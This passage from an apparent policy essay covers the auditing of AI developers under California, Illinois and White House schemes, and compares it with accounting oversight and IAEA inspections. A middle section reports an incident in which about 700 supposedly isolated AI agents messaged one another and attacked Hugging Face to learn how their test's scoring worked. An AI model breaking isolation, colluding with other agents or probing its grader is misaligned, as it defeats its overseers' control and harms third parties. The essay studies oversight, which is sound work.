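But the law states that no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework in his California State Senate press release. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards based on the law and advanced standards for companies that wanted to exceed them, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final version leaves the work to an existing agency.

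A company might still want an audit to use in court. If someone sues over harm done by an AI system, a judge or jury may consider whether the company had an audit that met the agency's standards, but the audit does not settle the case. This seems a sensible compromise, because if an audit gave complete protection from lawsuits, a company could buy immunity from a lenient auditor.

The companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting such an audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants are partly exempt because California's accountancy board already supervises them and would investigate complaints.

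One independence rule became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. A 2025 draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. Auditors will know throughout that they can apply to the company as soon as the audit ends, so the rule gives little protection against the problem that Spinoza tried to prevent by banning syndics from any later office.

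The agency estimated that running the scheme in the 2025 draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The state plans to use registration fees to help pay for it, but that may be difficult if few auditors register. The Business Software Alliance (2025), an industry group, opposed the same draft.

California can discipline auditors but does not require AI companies to hire them, while Illinois requires companies to hire auditors whom nobody disciplines. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal law, the "Great American AI Act", that would do both by requiring large developers to hire auditors licensed and overseen by the federal government. Illinois already lets companies follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal audit rules are at least equivalent.

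### What the companies promised

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Under the accord, each company is to control its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

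Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to meet and develop standards themselves. They also agreed that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine models before release. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's task force has since met the companies and set a deadline for the outside auditor. A deadline makes it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the accord remains voluntary and the government has named no penalty for missing the deadline.

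| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Only because it promised to |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | The company | Usually the company | The accord leaves this open |
| Who licenses or removes auditors? | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
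| What may the auditor see? | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever the client agrees to | The accord leaves this open |
| Who receives the findings? | The company, then the state and public in redacted form | The company | A committee of the company's board |
| Can the auditor stop a release? | No | No | No |

Avani Desai, who runs a firm that assesses cybersecurity and AI systems, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in a commentary on the accord (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The headline refers to a "giant loophole". Her question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors.

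Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to go further by having outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei called for all AI companies to do this in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to it without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could follow a model's training day to day and see problems that the company had fixed or hidden before an annual audit. But the company can end the arrangement at will unless the evaluator's contract prevents this.

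The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners inside the largest American banks, and after the financial crisis it asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why they had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the bankers and hesitated to challenge them, partly because they relied on the bankers for information. This happened even though the New York Fed could send its examiners back against a bank's wishes. An AI evaluator who needs a company's invitation has even more reason to stay on good terms with it, so it would matter a great deal who could end the placement and whether the evaluator could publish a reason for leaving.

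### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, is an example of what an outsider can achieve with a company's cooperation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the incident, and METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published their own.

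METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their likely motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Storing the answers more securely might therefore not prevent a repeat, because agents may try to understand any scoring system that affects them.

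The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, according to a news report in the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is roughly $330 per agent. OpenAI provided the access for free, and the model came from the same family as the agents under investigation.

Both facts limit the investigation's independence. Few nonprofits could spend $400,000 on a single incident, so OpenAI's gift probably determined how thorough METR could be. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does accept free access and credits. Nobody at METR gets richer from these, but METR could not do this kind of work without them. The model, meanwhile, might have misread the records in the same places where related models had misbehaved. A second review with a competitor's model would help to show whether it had, but would mean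 giving that model access to OpenAI's records.

METR described its investigation as brief and relied on OpenAI for both records and computing. The results still embarrassed OpenAI, which suggests that an evaluator can accept a company's help without producing a flattering report. METR has a reputation to protect and other sources of money, and OpenAI had reason to seek a credible outside account because the victim had already made the attack public. A company whose agents had broken into only its own systems would be under much less pressure to invite an outside investigator.

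The report gave other people evidence to act on, but METR could not order OpenAI to change anything. The pledges on embedded evaluators came less than three weeks later. The timing suggests that the report may have prompted them, though Amodei may well have had the idea before he read METR's findings.

The Illinois law might not have uncovered the attack sooner. It requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have argued that the July attack did not qualify. An annual auditor might then have found the attack months later, if the company's framework made it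 relevant.

### How accountants came to have an overseer

Large American accounting firms used to review one another's work, under a Public Oversight Board that the profession paid for. Firms that reviewed one another could trade leniency, like the guards in Hurwicz's circle. In its last review of Arthur Andersen, Deloitte found that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance of good work. The review came out in January 2002, a few weeks after Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients, went bankrupt following years of misleading accounts.

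Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen also shredded Enron documents once an investigation was likely. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to misstatements in its accounts that eventually totaled about $11 billion. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month with almost no opposition.

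The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB. An accounting firm must register with it before auditing a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of each firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They publish the serious failures they find, without naming the clients. Criticisms of a firm's general quality controls remain secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors may be relying on a badly run firm in the meantime.

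The PCAOB can fine, suspend or ban firms and individuals. In April 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty, after hundreds of staff had shared answers to training tests and the firm had given the inspectors false information about it. Unlike California's agency, the PCAOB oversees audits that companies must buy.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is funded mainly by a fee on listed companies, in proportion to their size, so the accounting firms it inspects have no control over its budget. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, appoints the PCAOB's five members, approves its budget and rules, and hears appeals against its penalties. The SEC originally needed a good reason to dismiss a member. In 2010 the Supreme Court held in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that the Constitution did not allow this much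 protection, so the SEC can now dismiss members at will. The chain of oversight runs from the company to its auditor, then to the PCAOB, the SEC and finally the president. *Trump v. Slaughter* has probably increased the president's control over the SEC.

Sarbanes-Oxley also moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to independent members of its board, banned auditors from selling most other services to the same client, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Under this much-copied reform, the company still pays its auditor and can replace it, so the reform did not go as far as Gujarat's central payment and random assignment of auditors.

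### Whether inspections made audits better

For years, China refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on its territory, even those auditing companies listed in New York, and several European countries also kept inspectors out for a time. This created something close to a natural experiment. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors in these countries with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, so national habits are a less likely explanation.

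Investors also seem to have noticed. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared companies that came under the inspection regime at different times, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's profit figures afterwards. However, *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies choosing an auditor paid little attention to the PCAOB's published reports, though they had responded to the old peer reviews. The likely reason is that the PCAOB keeps so much secret. Inspections can therefore improve auditors' work without telling the public much about which auditors are good.

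After two decades of inspections, the inspectors still find a worrying number of poorly done audits. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors pick many audits that look risky. An audit with a gap in its evidence may also have reached the right answer.

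China stopped refusing inspections only after Congress put pressure on it. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove companies from American stock exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three years running, a period that it later shortened to two. In 2022 the inspectors gained full access for the first time. They found serious failures in all four audits they examined at KPMG's firm in mainland China and in three of the four at PwC's in Hong Kong. This suggests that AI auditors who depend on a company's permission may gain access quite quickly once refusal carries a serious penalty.

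### Capture and the attempts to absorb the board

The PCAOB has had trouble with capture. KPMG hired some of its employees, and between 2015 and 2017 the firm used leaked lists to learn which of its audits the inspectors would examine. KPMG staff went back over the working papers for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. At least one of the people who leaked the information hoped for a job at the firm. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Surprise matters to any inspection, and the colleges in Gujarat also arrived unannounced. An inspectorate's employee who hopes to work for the inspected firm can tell it what will be examined without writing a false report.

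Administrations of both parties have also changed the board's leadership. The SEC dismissed its chairman, William Duhnke, in June 2021 under President Biden, after complaints that enforcement had slackened. Under his successor, Erica Williams, the board imposed record fines. She left in July 2025 after the SEC's new chairman asked her to resign, and the SEC then approved a smaller budget for 2026 and appointed mostly new members. Neither change was illegal, but a firm facing a serious investigation now has some reason to wait for the next election, after which the board may have new leaders.

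A more drastic plan nearly succeeded in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that the SEC could do the job without a second organisation whose budget Congress did not control. Williams replied that the government would lose experienced inspectors and might have to renegotiate access to dozens of countries, including China. Senators dropped the measure after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. That ruling was procedural, so the PCAOB remains vulnerable to another attempt.

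Absorbing the board into the SEC would probably have reduced its independence less than the argument suggested, because the SEC already controls the board and can dismiss its members. The fee on listed companies may be the more valuable protection. If inspectors had to compete with the SEC's other departments for money from Congress, a hostile majority could cut their funding without passing a law against them.

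### Proposals for AI

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) asked the same question as Desai. They surveyed 152 people who audit algorithms and interviewed ten. Their recommendations include compulsory audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, a formal way to report harm, and some kind of evaluation or accreditation for auditors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) added that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account, because somebody must choose what to audit, secure access and act on the results.

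Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would let the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one, and the licensed regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would inspect them and could withdraw a licence. California's verification organisations resemble this plan without the compulsion. Competition is also its weak point, since the customer is the company under regulation, and a company may prefer the regulator that asks the fewest questions. Everything then depends on how well the government inspects. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of those customers.)

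If auditors published their methods, other experts could judge their work, as SB 813's annual summaries partly allow. Auditors should probably still keep their test questions secret, because a company could train a model to answer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes stating how much confidence an audit deserves, using four levels of assurance that range from an audit of limited length to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Such labels would at least let a board or an insurer distinguish a week of reading documents from a year of independent tests. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, founded an institute to promote audits of AI companies.

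The level an auditor can examine depends on its access. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that someone who can only type questions into a model will miss faults that could be found by examining its internal workings, training data and documentation. Companies worry about leaks, but auditors can often reduce that risk by doing this work on the company's own computers.

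Rotation would reduce the value of pleasing a client. In the example above, an auditor stood to lose $4.5 million in future profits by writing a harsh report in its first year. A three-year limit would reduce this to $1 million, and in the third year the auditor would lose nothing. But a new auditor takes time to understand a complicated company. American accounting firms made this argument when the PCAOB considered compulsory rotation of firms in 2011, and the PCAOB dropped the idea after opposition in Congress. Gujarat's old rules limited how long an audit firm could stay with a plant, and the auditors lied anyway, so rotation is unlikely to be enough.

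Legal protection may be more urgent, because an auditor who discovers a serious danger needs to be able to tell somebody. Since 1995, American securities law has set out what an accountant must do on finding a significant illegal act that a company's managers will not correct:

1. The auditor reports its conclusions to the board of directors.
2. The company has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
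3. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it also resigns.
4. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor for what that report says.

SB 315 has no such provision for AI auditors, though a short amendment could add one. State officials would then learn of the worst findings before the company had redacted them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue independent researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. These researchers are not paid by the company and have no obligations to it, so they are also a useful check on its paid auditor.

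Liability would give auditors a reason to be careful. Investors can sue an accountant who approved false accounts, and people harmed by an AI system might be allowed to sue an auditor who negligently approved it. But a small audit firm could not pay the damages for even one of the incidents the Illinois law is concerned with, which kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance, would keep some of the incentive and give insurers a financial stake in the auditor's competence.

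### Are there enough auditors?

Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI models, and the companies they would audit can usually pay them more. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, told Rewind 93.5 that a growing number of small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. There may be enough auditors, since only a handful of companies are large enough for the law to cover, but it is unclear whether accounting firms can judge a test of biological weapons knowledge.

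The small number of clients creates a different problem. A specialist firm that audits four AI developers would lose a quarter of its business if one of them left, so it would be reluctant to offend any of them. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can survive the loss of almost any one of them, but Andersen's partners in Houston were still reluctant to offend Enron, their largest client. This is a strong argument for paying AI auditors from a common fund, which would be easy to run with so few companies involved.

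The companies or the auditors themselves could also gain influence over licensing. SB 813 requires California's agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs their knowledge, and rivals may expose each other's self-serving proposals, but the companies all benefit from cheap and predictable audits. Established auditors benefit from criteria that keep newcomers out. The public reports that SB 813 requires from the working groups and the approved organisations should make both kinds of influence easier to detect.

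Even an excellent AI auditor would lack the financial auditor's most useful advantage, which is that other people have agreed in advance to act if it refuses to approve a company's accounts. A listed company has to publish audited accounts. If its auditor refuses to approve them, the auditor can't order the company to do anything, but lenders may demand their money and the stock exchange may remove the company. Nobody has agreed to act on AI audits in this way. A state could decline to buy models without a satisfactory audit, or an insurer could refuse to cover them, and either would give auditors a power that no AI company could take away. Until then, a developer that receives a damning report in Illinois can publish it with the permitted redactions, pay any fine, and release its next model on schedule.

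## The International Atomic Energy Agency and proposals for an AI counterpart

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, can inspect a country and declare a breach, but it cannot force the country to comply. Its governing board reports the worst findings to the UN Security Council, which can impose economic sanctions or authorise war. Governments agreed to this arrangement in advance, whereas they have not agreed who should act on the findings of AI auditors. Several recent proposals would create a similar agency for AI.

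### How the agency inspects a country

The IAEA's 1956 Statute lets the agency inspect a state only if that state has agreed to inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to sign an inspection agreement but exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. These five also have vetoes in the UN Security Council.

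Under the model agreement, which the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. If more material is missing than measurement error can explain, the state may have diverted it to a weapon.

Routine inspectors may visit only agreed points in each plant, usually with a day's or a week's notice, though they can make some visits unannounced. The agreement also limits inspection to 50 days a year for each reactor. For plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the annual limit is 30 × √*E* days or 450 days, whichever is higher, where *E* is the amount of material, weighted by how enriched it is. The limit therefore only doubles when the material quadruples, from 600 days for a plant with 400 units to 1,200 days for one with 1,600.

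If the agency thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection of places outside its routine inspections, but it must first consult the state and obtain its agreement. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to comply without waiting for arbitration, though the state can still deny inspectors entry.

The Board can report a state without proving that it diverted anything. A finding that the agency cannot verify that nothing is missing is enough, so a state cannot prevent an adverse finding by locking out the inspectors. The Board then calls on the state to put matters right and informs all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's technical help and ask for equipment back, which matters only to a state that wants the help. The Statute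 lists guards among the agency's staff, but apparently to protect nuclear material in the agency's own stores.

### Iraq: inspectors with an army behind them

In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and missed a secret weapons programme partly on the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 ordered it to give up the programme and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. An oil embargo was to last until Iraq complied.

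Iraq resisted at first. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were chasing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September Iraq held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not give back documents about the weapons programme. The UN Security Council backed the inspectors, and Iraq let them leave with the documents. By late 1997 the agency had found no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons material.

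The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002 under the threat of another war. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, and American investigators later concluded that he had been right.

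Inspection therefore worked in Iraq, at least once the inspectors had wide access and a credible threat of force behind them. But other governments made that threat, and they did not need the agency's permission to carry it out. The agency needed their help to gain access to Iraq's sites, but had no power to stop them from invading when its findings gave them no reason to.

### North Korea: a breach without a penalty

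North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors found from chemical analysis of samples that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

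The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. China opposed sanctions, and in May the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under an October 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants, under the agency's monitoring, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. In Spinoza's terms, the Americans had bound North Korea by benefits, and the arrangement lasted about eight years.

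The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The Board reported the country to the Council again in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

The inspectors had done their job well, catching a false declaration about a very small amount of plutonium. But under the model agreement, safeguards last only as long as a state belongs to the treaty, and any member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea could therefore end its inspectors' mandate whenever it chose, without having to wait for it to expire as President Morales did with CICIG's.

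### Iran: inspection during a war

The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions, but the United States left it in 2018 and the sanctions returned in 2025.

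On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again, this time for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. MyJoyOnline gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

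Iran then passed a law that sends every inspection request through its Supreme National Security Council, according to ABNA's *Grossi*. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites (Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*), but not to the bombed ones. A new war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026.

The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* names Russia, China and Niger as the opponents. An analyst in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called the vote "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China can veto any penalty.

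In November the agency proposed that Iran take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, and said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, refused access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected the request was an attempt to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

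Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon, so Iran had enough for ten if it enriched the uranium further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the stock is at one site but cannot check. Inspection has therefore failed, though this does not prove that Iran is building a bomb.

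Gharibabadi's suspicion is convenient for Iran, but it has some basis. An accurate report on what had survived the bombing would be useful to anyone planning to bomb again, and American spies used a separate UN inspection commission in Iraq during the 1990s. The threat of force helped inspectors get into Iraq in 1991, but it gives a state a reason to refuse them if the state expects their findings to guide an attack.

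### Who controls the agency

The Board has 35 member states, each with one vote. The outgoing Board gives some seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference, where every member of the agency has a vote, elects the other 22 for two years. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no state has a veto. Russia and China therefore could not stop the report on Iran from reaching the Council, though they can block the Council's response.

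The Board appoints the director general for four years, with the Conference's approval, and he works under the Board's control. He and his staff may not take instructions from any government. The budget needs two-thirds of the votes in both the Board and the Conference, so 12 of the 35 Board members can block it if all of them vote. The inspectors' job security and budget thus depend on the states they inspect, though no single state can dismiss them or stop their pay.

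Legal checks on the agency are weaker. A state can take most disputes about its safeguards agreement to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. But the model agreement excludes the most important dispute, over a finding that the agency cannot verify the state's declarations. The Board decides that matter itself, though it must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The Statute does not stop an accused state that sits on the Board from voting on its own case.

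The Board is therefore partly a court and partly a meeting of diplomats. The Statute requires it to report a breach, yet it took fifteen months to report Iran after the finding of June 2025. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three postponements. The delays left time for negotiation, which may have been sensible, but an overseer that waits for a good diplomatic moment is less predictable than one that has to act on the evidence. Iran's complaint that such votes are political is partly true, but that does not make the inspectors' reports wrong.

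### Three ideas for an AI agency

One proposal comes from Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They would base an AI treaty organisation on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, with three layers of inspection:

- continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, plus data that companies volunteer;
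- visits to data centres after an anomaly or a state's request, and routine visits to the largest;
- challenge inspections that begin automatically when computing data look suspicious.

The automatic trigger is the most original part. States seldom demand a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful friend, and no state has ever used the right to demand one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. With a trigger, nobody has to make an accusation, but the members would have to decide how sensitive it should be. If the agency watched 1,000 data centres and each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any day, it would receive about 365 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold would reduce that work, but the agency might then miss a real breach. One advantage is that the members would argue about the threshold before they knew who would be caught.

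Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave out penalties, voting rules and any body that would review the agency. They also mention that AI companies could hire away the people who inspect them. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligent AI under present conditions. Under Article IX, inspectors could interview researchers who had worked on forbidden topics, and the agency could monitor where those researchers live and work. Each state would set its own criminal penalties. Yudkowsky and Soares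 also want governments to be ready, as a last resort, to destroy an illegal data centre by force, so states, not the agency, would hold the strongest sanction.

Tracking people's movements would be far more intrusive than counting uranium. It might be the only way to enforce a ban on ideas, which a researcher can carry across a border in her head, but it would also give the agency information that a government could use against critics or exiles. An agency with this power would need an independent court more than the IAEA does. *A Narrow Path* (2024), published by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes both an international AI agency and a tribunal.

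The online journal War on the Rocks considers an agreement whose parties would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. This would remove some of the bargaining that delayed the report on Iran. But the journal points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A government that no longer wanted the agreement could refuse to apply the consequences, just as it could vote against them on a board.

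Voting rules would be especially hard to settle. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws a lesson from the IAEA's Board, which reserves seats for technically advanced states while also representing every region. An AI agency that copied this would have the United States and China help judge their own companies. Under simple majority voting, countries with no advanced AI to give up could outvote either of them, and either might refuse to join for that reason. If each had a veto, it could block any finding against itself.

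### Does wider membership weaken inspection?

Sprint and hackathon teams have recently tried to answer this using a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. One team scored 128 agreements on the right to inspect, the burden of compliance and the power to contest a finding. It concluded that treaties between two states had stronger inspection and heavier duties than treaties with many members, which offered more consultation. If so, an AI agency open to every country might consult most of its members but give them little right to inspect.

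The sample of 128 is less informative than it sounds. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, who used the same set, date it from 1817 to 2021 and find that nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight at all. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found 99 verification mechanisms in only 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 agreements for the same 99. Their figures for who does the inspecting largely agree:

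| | Treaties between two states | Treaties with more members |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | 61 | 38 |
| States inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international body inspects | 5% | 47% |

One treaty can contain many of these 99 mechanisms, so they are not independent of each other. Most of the inspection rules in the left-hand column probably come from a few treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had similar arsenals and could each retaliate if the other cheated. Those conditions, rather than having only two parties, may explain why their inspections were strict. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

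Chennery and colleagues also found a contrary pattern, in which international bodies ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected breach but only 21 of all 99 mechanisms. Challenges made up 43% of the international bodies' mechanisms, against 5% of those in which states inspect each other. These numbers are small and describe rights on paper, including the chemical weapons challenge, which nobody has used. The scores also record only whether a treaty contains a mechanism, not whom it burdens. The NPT therefore scores as fairly even-handed, although it exempts the five nuclear powers.

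The trade-off is plausible, but the evidence is too thin to treat it as a general rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and still gives its inspectors strong rights. Chennery and colleagues propose starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI companies, and building an international inspectorate more slowly. National AI institutes could do some of the early work if governments gave them the power to compel cooperation.

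### Too weak or too strong

In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger nuclear agency than the IAEA. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous nuclear activity, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union refused because it expected to lose most votes and would have had to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. The IAEA, created a decade later, had powers that both sides could accept.

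Hegel's dilemma about Fichte's ephors applies here too. An agency weaker than a great power cannot coerce it, and one of equal strength might only produce a deadlock. An agency strong enough to overpower the United States or China would need weapons, or perhaps AI systems, that no other state could match. Whoever captured it could then rule everyone else unchecked. Some people also oppose much milder limits on AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that states are investing in AI because it can greatly increase their power, and that a state that obeyed a treaty would lose some of that power to one that cheated.

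The IAEA's history suggests that an agency of its kind is more likely to be too weak than too powerful. In all three countries, the agency's findings were better than other governments' responses to them, and it never came close to dominating a state. That assessment would change if an AI agency had its own military force or the sole right to run the most advanced models.

States could give an AI agency more influence without giving it an army. A few countries, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, control important steps in making advanced chips. If they agreed to supply only data centres that the agency had certified, it could deny a data centre these chips by withholding a certificate. This power would depend on several governments keeping their promise, so it would be less secure than one the agency held alone, but also harder to abuse for someone who captured the agency. It would work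 poorly against a country with its own chip factories or a large stock of chips already installed.

The supply of chips matters more because the Security Council would be a poor place to report the leading AI powers. As permanent members, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself, even if an AI agency had proved a breach. The IAEA has never had to ask the Council to punish a permanent member for a breach, because the NPT leaves those members' weapons outside IAEA inspections.
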